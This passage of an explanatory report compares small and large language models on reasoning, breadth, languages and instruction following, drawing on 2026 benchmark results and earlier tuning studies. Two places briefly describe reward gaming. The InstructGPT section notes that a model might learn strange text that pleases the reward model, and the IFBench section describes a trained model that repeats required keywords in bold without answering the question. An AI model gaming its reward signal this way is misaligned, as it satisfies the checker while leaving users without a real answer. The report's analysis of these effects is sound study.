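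Nobody has run that experiment with VibeThinker's recipe. The closest evidence comes from the team's two models. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker-1.5B scored 74.4 on AIME25. VibeThinker-3B, which is twice the size, scored 91.4. That 17-point gain is steeper than the gains in recall that Fouilhé and colleagues measured, 21 to 26 points for a tenfold increase in size. If size caused the gain, reasoning was still far from levelling off at 1.5 billion parameters. But the team also changed the base model and improved the training between the two versions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from size.

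The hypothesis is also imprecise. Xu and colleagues do not estimate how many parameters a given level of reasoning takes, and they offer no independent way to tell a reasoning problem from a knowledge problem. Without one, a defender could attribute any failure on a programming test to missing knowledge. Researchers could settle individual cases by adding the relevant theorem or algorithm to the prompt. The small model had lacked knowledge if it then caught up with the large one, and reasoning ability if it did not.

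### Whether the scores reflect real ability

A model may score highly on a published test because it has already seen the questions. *MathArena*, which evaluates models on new mathematics contests as soon as organisers release the problems, found strong signs that this had happened with AIME 2024. Xu and colleagues removed training text that overlapped with their tests, but filters of this kind look for shared strings of words and can miss a reworded problem. VibeThinker did slightly better on the 2026 examination than on the 2025 one, whereas memorisation would be expected to help more with the 2025 questions, which had been online a year longer.

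The best evidence comes from programming contests held on LeetCode, a practice site, between 25 April and 31 May 2026. VibeThinker-3B had finished training by then, according to The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well*. The team had the model write four Python solutions to each of the four problems in eight contests. Of the 128 programs, 123 passed all the hidden tests on the first submission. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 128, GPT-5.2 122, Kimi K2.5 116 and Claude Opus 4.6 111.

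VibeThinker can't have memorised the answers, because the contest problems did not exist when it was trained. Its training may still explain the result, since the team says the training concentrated on this style of problem. The contests contain only 32 problems, and four of VibeThinker's five failures came in a single contest, so its lead over GPT-5.2 means little. The ranking is also a poor measure of general programming ability, since it puts GPT-5 mini ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

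Comparisons with other models are less reliable than VibeThinker's own scores. Raschka notes that the other models' scores come from published reports and leaderboards, which used different settings. The VibeThinker team's first report gives SmolLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, an AIME25 score of 26.9, while the second gives it 36.7. This difference may come from different settings or a mistake, but it is larger than most of the gaps between VibeThinker and the large models.

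Outside users have posted informal tests on WeiboAI's discussion page, with results that vary by task. One user called the model exceptionally good after giving it hard contest-style problems, such as counting the ways to place four rooks on a six-by-six chessboard under certain conditions. Another found it far worse than Qwen3.5-4B at writing linear algebra code from research papers and suspected it had been heavily tuned to benchmarks. A third could not get it to produce a working web version of the board game Gomoku. WeiboAI replied that the release is meant for contest-style problems rather than everyday software work, and that it does not support tools. The two critics ran versions with rounded parameters, which may have made the model worse. These reports cover only a handful of prompts, but they are consistent with the team's description of the model as a specialist.

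### Other small reasoning models

Nanbeige4.1-3B and several other small or mid-sized models also had strong reported results in reasoning in 2026, which makes it less likely that VibeThinker's results are a fluke. Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26* lists ZAYA1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and uses only 0.7 billion for each token, at 89.1%. It lists Mistral-Small-4, with 119 billion parameters, at 86.4%, and the dense 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3.1-32B-Think at 78.9%. The Decoder also mentions Falcon H1R 7B, from Abu Dhabi, whose developers say it matches models two to seven times its size.

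All these results are for problems with short answers or runnable code. Proofs are harder to fake and harder to check, and in December 2026 a model small enough for a phone reached gold-medal standard on them. The model, MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B from the Chinese company ModelBest, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters per token. It scored 32 of 42 points on the problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the gold-medal cutoff was 29, according to Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026). The model worked offline and two mathematicians marked its proofs, but nobody supervised the test. On that year's Chinese Mathematical Olympiad it scored 123 of 126 points, which the Chinese Mathematical Society recognised as a gold-medal score.

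MiniCPM5 is a mid-sized model by total parameter count, and ModelBest gave it extra computation on the olympiad problems. It wrote a proof, looked for the weakest step, repaired that step and checked again. In a separate trial, the article's writer gave it the first problem of the 2026 olympiad, which involves repeatedly replacing two numbers on a blackboard with others built from their common factors. In just under five minutes, the model identified the operation as Euclid's method applied to the exponents of prime numbers, tested the idea on the pair 6 and 4, and produced a proof whose main steps matched those of a published solution.

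MiniCPM5 scored 64.1 on IMO-ProofBench, a test of written proofs. The best of ten rivals, which included dense models of about 30 billion parameters, scored 35.8. MiniCPM5 has half the parameters of its competitors, so its lead must come mostly from training and from how the models used their thinking. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, MiniCPM5 scored only 11. That was the highest score for any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters, but another open model, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, had scored 20 two weeks earlier.

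### The large models behind the small ones

VibeThinker depended on stronger models at several points. These models solved the new problems often enough to provide an answer key, and they wrote the solutions from which VibeThinker first learned to reason at length. Xu and colleagues do not name these models. When a user asked why VibeThinker identified itself as DeepSeek, WeiboAI answered that some of the mathematics training data came from open internet collections of mixed origin. That would explain the misidentification, but it does not show whether the team also used DeepSeek's models directly.

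If a 3-billion-parameter model such as VibeThinker solves unfamiliar contest problems, then 3 billion parameters are enough to solve them, whoever wrote the examples it learned from. This does not show that a developer could have trained it without a large model. Training may need a large model to discover good solutions, even if a small one can learn to produce them afterwards.

Reinforcement learning makes a small model less dependent on its teachers, because a program that checks answers can reward solutions that no teacher wrote. In principle, the small model could surpass its teachers this way. VibeThinker doesn't show how far a small model can get without teachers, because its reinforcement learning began only after it had trained on their solutions. To find out, a team would have to apply the same reinforcement learning directly to the base model and compare the two results.

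Using a teacher adds a one-time cost, because the developer pays for its solutions once and every copy of the small model then runs without it. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the developer also doesn't have to train it or ask its owner for access. Small models trained this way should therefore spread contest-level reasoning quickly once a large model has it. But if they can't get far beyond their teachers, the first model to solve a new kind of problem will usually be a large one.

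## How wide a range of tasks small models cover

VibeThinker-3B matches large models in contest mathematics, but its developers do not intend it for everyday software work. A general assistant also has to translate, operate other software, read long documents and answer questions in many languages. Breadth is how many such tasks a model does well, and a model that lacks one of these abilities can still have the same average score as other models. In an average over 20 tests, losing 20 points on one test lowers the average by only one point, and gains of about one point on each of the other 19 make up for it.

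### Two models with nearly the same average

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion total parameters (41 billion active), and Inkling-Small, with 276 billion (12 billion active). The larger model scores 41 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the smaller one 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). The table groups 19 results from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) by kind of task. These are the text tests scored in per cent, except those on safety. In agent tasks, a model works in several steps with software tools.

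| Kind of task | Tests | Inkling-Small ahead or within 3 points | Its weakest result, with Inkling's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4 | 4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1: 64.7 (63.8) |
| Other agent tasks | 4 | 3 | Tau 3 Banking: 15.5 (23.7) |
| Reasoning | 8 | 8 | AIME 2026: 95.5 (97.1) |
| Instruction following | 1 | 1 | IFBench: 82.2 (79.8) |
| Knowledge | 2 | 1 | SimpleQA Verified: 20.6 (43.9) |

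Inkling-Small beats Inkling or comes within 3 points of it on 17 of the 19 tests, and its average is 0.3 points higher. Yet it scores less than half as much as Inkling on SimpleQA Verified, the only test that mainly measures recall of obscure facts. The gap is 2 points on the other knowledge test, Global-MMLU-Lite, which is multiple-choice. If the card had included five tests of recall instead of one, Inkling would have had the higher average.

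Results also vary among agent tasks. Inkling-Small scores 9 points higher than the larger model on Toolathlon Verified, which involves many different software tools, but 8 points lower on Tau 3 Banking, which simulates customer service at a bank. It also scores higher on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office tasks, but Artificial Analysis found that the two models met almost the same share of the marking criteria (20% and 19%) and that the smaller model's advantage was mostly in how it presented its work.

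The knowledge gap also appears on AA-Omniscience, where Inkling-Small answered 31% of questions correctly and Inkling answered 40%. Inkling-Small's hallucination rate was slightly lower (57% against 63%), so its lower score on that benchmark comes from having less knowledge.

The two models differed in training as well as size. According to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab began training the smaller model later, with a different mix of text and an improved recipe. It also trained an early version partly by distillation from Inkling, then gave it two more weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. These changes probably account for much of its strength in programming and reasoning, and a 975-billion-parameter model with the same training might well regain the lead. Inkling-Small still trails in factual recall despite the better recipe, as one would expect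 if recall depends on total parameters.

Inkling-Small is itself a large model. It needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and its successor has 594 billion parameters, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The comparison therefore shows that a model can keep most of its breadth with about 70% fewer parameters, but it provides little evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

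### Breadth below 10 billion parameters

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family includes much smaller models. The table shows the family's results with thinking switched on. Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the models, published the results for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions on one model card and those for the two largest on another. The results for the two smallest come from noizu's *Qwen3.5 0.8B*, a user's copy of the team's card.

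| Model | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Instructions (IFBench) | Long documents (AA-LCR) | Customer service (TAU2-Bench) | Calling functions (BFCL-V4) | Translation (WMT24++) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.3 | 21.0 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.5 | 41.3 | 25.6 | 48.8 | 43.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 79.1 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 79.9 | 50.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.5 | 64.5 | 63.0 | 79.1 | 66.1 | 72.6 |
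| Qwen3.5-27B | 86.1 | 76.5 | 66.1 | 79.0 | 68.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 86.7 | 76.1 | 66.9 | 79.5 | 72.2 | 78.3 |

The smallest model is weak at everything, and Qwen recommends it for prototypes and for fine-tuning on single tasks. It tends to get stuck in loops while thinking, which may be why it scores only 11.9% on GPQA, less than half of what guessing would give. Models gain most of their breadth between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. From 4 to 27 billion, the gains range from nothing in customer service to 18 points in function calling. From 27 to 122 billion, no score changes by more than 4 points, though the 122-billion-parameter model uses only 10 billion parameters per token.

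The table's knowledge column comes from a multiple-choice test, so the table doesn't establish that a model with 4 billion parameters nearly matches a large one. Qwen's cards include no text-only test of recall, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports results from one, AA-Omniscience. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 12.8% of its questions correctly and the 9-billion-parameter model 14.7%.

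Larger models also score higher on harder agent tests. On VITA-Bench, which covers services such as deliveries and travel, the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 22.0, 29.8 and 41.9. On DeepPlanning, a test of long plans with many constraints, they scored 17.6, 18.0 and 22.6. The family's largest model, with 397 billion parameters, scored 49.7 and 34.3, according to Alibaba Cloud. The flat results in customer service are therefore due more to that particular test than to a general limit on the benefits of size.

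The scores of Google's Gemma 4 models vary more with size when the models use tools. The table shows scores from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) on the three parts of TAU2-Bench and on Terminal-Bench Hard, where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The parameter counts for the two smallest models, from Google DeepMind's model card, include large lookup tables that add little computation.

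| Model | Total parameters | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Terminal-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1 billion | 34.6 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 67.1 | 52.0 | 18.4 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 77.6 | 75.0 | 54.4 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 86.4 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 36 |

Small Gemma 4 models seem unable to do customer service reliably. Yet Qwen3.5-4B, with half the parameters of Gemma 4 E4B, scored 79.9 on the same benchmark, TAU2-Bench. Qwen corrected some errors in the airline section, which may have raised its score slightly, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Training seems to determine whether a small model can handle such tasks, at least when they are no harder than those in TAU2-Bench.

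Small Qwen3.5 models also generate much more text to reach their scores. Artificial Analysis reports that the 9-billion-parameter model generated about 260 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while the 397-billion-parameter model generated 86 million. The large model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per active parameter per token, the small model did about 1.6 times as much arithmetic on these tasks, although it needs less memory.

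### Rarer languages

A language is a large body of knowledge, with a vocabulary and grammar that a model can't derive from English. Small models should therefore do worst in languages with little training text, much as they do on rare facts.

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, tested how well open models from several families solve school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They wrote 100 problems as templates in each language and filled in the names and numbers of each template 20 times, for 30,000 questions. The calculation behind each problem is the same in every language, so differences in score come from the language. They then fitted a statistical model to the results. Model size had the largest effect on scores, followed by how much web text exists in the language. They estimated that a model with 32 billion parameters does as well in Marathi,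 which has about 80 million speakers, as one with 10 billion does in English.

The performance gap between common and rare languages narrowed as models grew and when they could reason before answering. However, the fitted statistical model explained only 23% of the variation in which languages each language model handled well. Two models of the same size can be weak in quite different languages, so a developer who needs a particular language has to test models on it.

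Grammar is a more basic test. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) evaluates models in 101 languages, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending. For example, the verb might agree with its subject in only one of the two sentences. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table compares two models before post-training. Cohere built the smaller one, TinyAya, to cover many languages.

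| Web text in the language | Languages | TinyAya (3.35 billion parameters) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 88.0% | 97.8% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 74.1% | 88.2% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 62.1% | 68.6% |

The two models perform almost equally in the seven most common languages and differ most in the third group, which includes Gujarati, Welsh and Breton. Neither does well in the rarest languages, probably because there is too little text for extra parameters to help much. The models come from different developers, so differences in training account for some of the gap.

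In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), the translation model with 1 billion parameters also fell furthest behind the larger ones on the hardest languages. *IndicIFEval* (2026) found that small models lost the most when instructions were in Indian languages instead of English. Mid-sized models also do worse in some languages. Qwen3-32B with thinking, the best open model on the medical tests in *HealMed* (2026), was 21.7 points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six widely used languages.

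### The dispute over sudden abilities

If some abilities appeared only above a certain size, no small model could cover the full range of tasks, however well trained. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) popularized this idea in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero up to several billion parameters and then improved sharply at 13 billion.

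Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. When they measured how far GPT-3's answers were from the correct ones, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size. They found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules.

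This argument explains the shape of many graphs, but the jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum cannot use one that is nearly right. Later research also suggests that some thresholds are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes at many points in their training. On some tests, every model did no better than guessing until its pre-training loss fell below a certain value, even under a continuous scoring rule. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. A small model can therefore gain such an ability by training on more text, unless its size keeps its loss above the threshold.

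Fine-tuning can also give weaker models an ability they would otherwise lack. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that when models were fine-tuned on a task, sudden improvement appeared in less capable models than it did without fine-tuning. The size at which general-purpose models first show an ability is therefore an unreliable guide to the size that ability needs.

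### Following objects through a story

Researchers once found entity tracking, the ability to keep track of people and things as a text describes what happens to them, only in large models. If a box holds only a key and someone takes it out, a reader can infer that the box is empty. Earlier researchers tested this with lists of numbered boxes and their contents. Text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed, and the first to succeed had trained on large amounts of computer code.

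Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, replaced the boxes with short, readable stories in which characters carry up to four objects between up to four places. The task is to identify where one object ends up. Drożdż and Heilbron compared the probabilities the models gave to a correct and an incorrect ending, so the models did not have to write an answer. They also gave the stories to 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each one and then chose between endings. After participants who scored below 50% were excluded, the rest chose correctly 79.3% of the time.

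The Pythia model with 410 million parameters performed at about the human level. Across the Pythia family, accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. This is a gain of about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no mistakes even on the most complicated stories, where people did worst. The results held when the stories used invented words or unlikely objects, so the models were not just relying on where objects are usually kept.

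Scores depended considerably on the form of the question. When instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models had to name the place themselves, they scored 55.3% at 1 billion parameters, 65.6% at 13 billion and 93.5% at 32 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model could already follow the story, since it preferred the correct ending 88.5% of the time before instruction tuning, but it couldn't yet put what it had followed into an answer. The jump at 32 billion therefore doesn't show that the ability to follow the story appeared suddenly.

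The stories are simpler than most real texts because objects move but never change or break. The earlier tests also asked what a box contains, which may be harder than saying where an object is. Even so, the study shows this ability in models with hundreds of millions of parameters, while earlier tests had found it only in models with billions. It also shows that larger models are better at the task.

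### Training a small model for one task

Many organisations need a model for only one task, such as sorting complaints or extracting dates from contracts. In narrow fine-tuning, a developer trains a general model further on a few hundred to many thousands of examples of the task with correct outputs, then tests it on examples held back from training.

Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory, so many developers train an adapter instead. The usual kind, called LoRA, adds the product of two narrow tables to each large table of parameters W:

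W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains only 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many. The developer can use one base model for many tasks by switching adapters.

In *LoRA Land*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach by fine-tuning ten models with at most 8 billion parameters on each of 31 tasks. The fine-tuned models beat GPT-4, then a leading model, by 10 points on average. GPT-4 had no fine-tuning for those tasks, and current large models would be harder to beat. In a more recent example, Wizwand's *Tool Use on TAU-2 & BFCL-V4 Multi-turn* lists an average of 47.4 for AgenticQwen-8B, apparently a version of Qwen3-8B trained for tool use. It beat both the ordinary Qwen3-8B (23.8) and Qwen3-32B (36.0), a general model four times its size, but scored below Qwen3-235B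 (52.0).

Fine-tuning a model for some tasks may make it worse at others, because the training changes parameters that the other tasks also use. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, then retested it on common-sense and science questions. Updating all the parameters taught the model more of the new subject than training adapters did, but also made it lose more of its earlier ability.

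Even general post-training can have this effect. In Chen and Jumelet's grammar tests, post-training lowered Gemma 4 31B's accuracy from 98.9% to 91.8% in the most common languages and from 88.2% to 77.0% in the third group. Part of the drop may come from presenting the sentences to post-trained models in a chat format. But the mid-sized Qwen3.5 model lost only 1 to 2 points in the same groups, so the damage depends on how developers train a model, and they can avoid most of it.

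Specialisation also does little for abilities that the extra training leaves out. None of the models in *HealMed* with extra medical training averaged more than 60% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, where the leading closed models reached 79% to 84%. TinyAya had a different weakness, in answering direct questions about grammar. It preferred the grammatical sentence in 77% of pairs, averaged over 101 languages, but when Chen and Jumelet asked it which sentence was correct, it was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

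## How models are taught to follow instructions, and what size adds

A model can have an ability and still not use it when asked. TinyAya's trouble with direct questions about grammar is a mild case, but a model fresh from pre-training has this problem with almost any request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI give two examples, using prompts they picked to illustrate the problem. When they asked the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options.

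GPT-3 was predicting how a page continues, as pre-training had taught it to do. A page that opens with a writing assignment often goes on to another assignment, and a question about code may come from an exam paper. Users could work around this by starting the prompt with a few example requests, each followed by a good response, so that a helpful answer became the likely continuation. This improved GPT-3's answers, but training the model to respond to instructions improved them more.

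### Tuning on tasks written as instructions

Google's FLAN was an early model trained this way. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification and wrote ten templates for each, most of which described the task in ordinary words as an instruction. They trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the resulting examples. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task, left a whole group out of training and tested the model on it to find out whether it had learned to follow instructions in general.

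FLAN beat GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw examples in the prompt. Models tuned on the same tasks without instructions did much worse on new tasks. FLAN's instruction tuning used only about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), or 0.01% of the text used in pre-training.

The same study contains the best-known evidence that instruction tuning needs a large model. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and tested each on kinds of task left out of the tuning. Tuning improved the results of the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened those of the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The team suggested that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks had used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for learning to follow new instructions.

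For the 8-billion-parameter model, that explanation is doubtful. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token carries at most 15 bits, so the tuning text contained at most 3.7 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 16 billion bits. The small models more likely learned the formats of a few dozen academic tasks and applied them where they did not fit. Google later widened the tuning to 1,836 tasks for its Flan-T5 models, and this time the small models improved too. The Flan-T5 models have 80 million to 11 billion parameters, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023).

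### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's InstructGPT models learned from people's judgments instead of academic datasets. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good responses to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the models trained on these demonstrations. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and a separate 6-billion-parameter model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. For each pair of responses to a prompt x, its loss was

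−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where r is the score it gives, y_w is the response the contractor ranked higher and y_l is the other one. If the better response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The reward model therefore learns to score responses in the order that people would put them in.

In the third step, the language model wrote responses to 31,000 new prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase

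r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and β sets its strength. Without this penalty, the model might learn to write strange text that scores well with the reward model.

The contractors preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included example responses. People who had not helped to train the models agreed. For the largest model, the first and third steps took 1.8% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training.

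This result compares a tuned small model with an untuned large one. Tuning did more for users than a hundredfold increase in parameters, but that doesn't prove that size does not matter for following instructions, as the result is often quoted to show. There were signs in the study that a tuned small model doesn't match a tuned large one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, tuning made the larger models more truthful but left the 1.3-billion-parameter one slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

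The choice of training instructions also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN's datasets too, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. Classification and question answering, which fill much of the academic collections, made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

### The case that following instructions takes few parameters

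Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. To test it, they tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no reinforcement learning.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time, and usually at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained on human preferences. LIMA also did better than a version of the same Llama model tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA's developers checked 50 of its responses themselves and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. Adding 30 example conversations to its training data raised the share of excellent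 replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

The amount of text in the tuning examples puts a rough limit on how much a model can learn from them. LIMA's examples contain about 750,000 tokens, or at most 11 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, even a word-for-word copy would fit into 5.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of a 3-billion-parameter model. A small model therefore has ample room for what such tuning teaches. Most of LIMA's tests used a model with 65 billion parameters, but tuning on 1,000 examples also worked for a 7-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model was more stable with 2,000 examples, but using 16 times as many examples of the same kind did not improve its responses.

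But a model must also be able to do the task it is given. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 and InstructGPT models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told to. The table gives their accuracy.

| Model | 350 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

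Tuning made almost no difference, and only the largest models had any success at the task. These models had little pre-training by current standards, so we can't infer from their sizes what a small model can do now. The pattern fits the idea that tuning brings out existing abilities rather than creating new ones.

Facts are the clearest example of what tuning doesn't teach. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on users' conversations with ChatGPT. The models became much better at staying on task, and crowd workers rated about 70% of their responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT used a list, a Llama model also used one in 13% of cases before this training and 81% afterwards. The share of its responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

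The answers were no more accurate, however. The table shows scores on Natural Questions.

| Model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After questions of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| Llama 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The best imitation model, when asked how one machine learning method improves on another, gave a confident, well-organised list in which every item was wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss this. Using a larger base model improved accuracy far more than adding conversations did. The last column shows that training on about 6,000 narrow examples could still raise the score, probably in part by helping the models recall facts they had already stored. Later training for recall also helped models do this.

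But tuning can teach more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics. The task examples led to far better results on that task. VibeThinker's gain of about 90 points from distillation and reinforcement learning is a much stronger example. A weaker form of the hypothesis is easier to defend. It holds that a model needs little extra capacity to learn that it should do what a prompt asks, but that doing it well depends on the rest of its training.

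### Testing exact instructions

Human ratings of helpfulness mix several qualities, so researchers needed a way to measure instruction following separately. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. There are 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, avoiding commas, or ending with an exact phrase. For one prompt, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, including the name, place and year, in fewer than 487 words, and the program counts the words.

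A prompt can contain several instructions. The strictest score counts a prompt only if the model followed all of them, while another gives credit for each instruction followed. Looser versions ignore bold type and an opening line such as "Sure, here it is". On the strictest score, GPT-4 reached 77% in 2023 and Google's PaLM 2 S reached 43%. A larger model did not necessarily do much better. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives average scores of 48.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 48.7 for one with 20 billion.

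Developers soon trained models to handle these 25 types, and models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that the models had learned the test's instructions rather than the general skill. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint. For example, a model might have to write two statements for every question, or put every fifth word in French. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

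### Reinforcement learning on instructions that a program can check

A program that grades a test can also supply rewards for training. Pyatkin and colleagues added up to six constraints to ordinary prompts, had a model write 16 responses to each prompt, and rewarded each response for every constraint it met. As in VibeThinker's training, responses that scored above the average for their prompt became more likely. The constraints came from IFEval and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench.

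The table shows how this affected Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval 2 uses another model to judge the general quality of responses.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewards for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The model gained 19 points on unseen constraints with no added parameters. Some of the gains were in basic skills, and its score on constraints about words, such as where a particular word must appear, rose from 7% to 48%. Training on a wider variety of constraints, and on several at once, helped it with new ones. A different method, training on pairs of better and worse responses written in advance, scored 79.7 on IFEval, compared with 89.7 for reinforcement learning with the same prompts and starting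 model.

The training also made the model's responses worse in other ways. One prompt contained a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, along with requirements for certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never answered the question. Adding a second reward, for general quality, prevented most of this damage but also removed most of the gain on IFBench.

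Training a model to reason before answering helped too. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which Tülu 3 comes. The resulting model scored 54.1 on IFBench, almost 10 points more than the trained Tülu model, but 4 points lower on IFEval. Following instructions is easier for a model that can plan a response and count its words first than for one that has to get each word right as it goes.

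Many instructions, such as a request for a friendly tone, can't be checked by counting. *VerIF* (2025) describes training that used code for countable constraints and a language model to judge style and content. The trained model scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the code checks and 74.7 without the judge. Scores rose even for most types of constraint left out of the training.

All this suggests that models need more than LIMA's 1,000 examples to learn to follow exact instructions. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models tuned on small, carefully selected sets did better on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full set gave the best results on IFEval. Training on more examples takes more time but no more memory, so this doesn't weaken the case that small models can learn the skill.

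### Small and large models in 2026

The table compares models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family with VibeThinker-3B and two large models from other developers. The Qwen3.5 scores come from Qwen and Alibaba Cloud, and the others from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Total parameters | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 89.8 | 59.2 |
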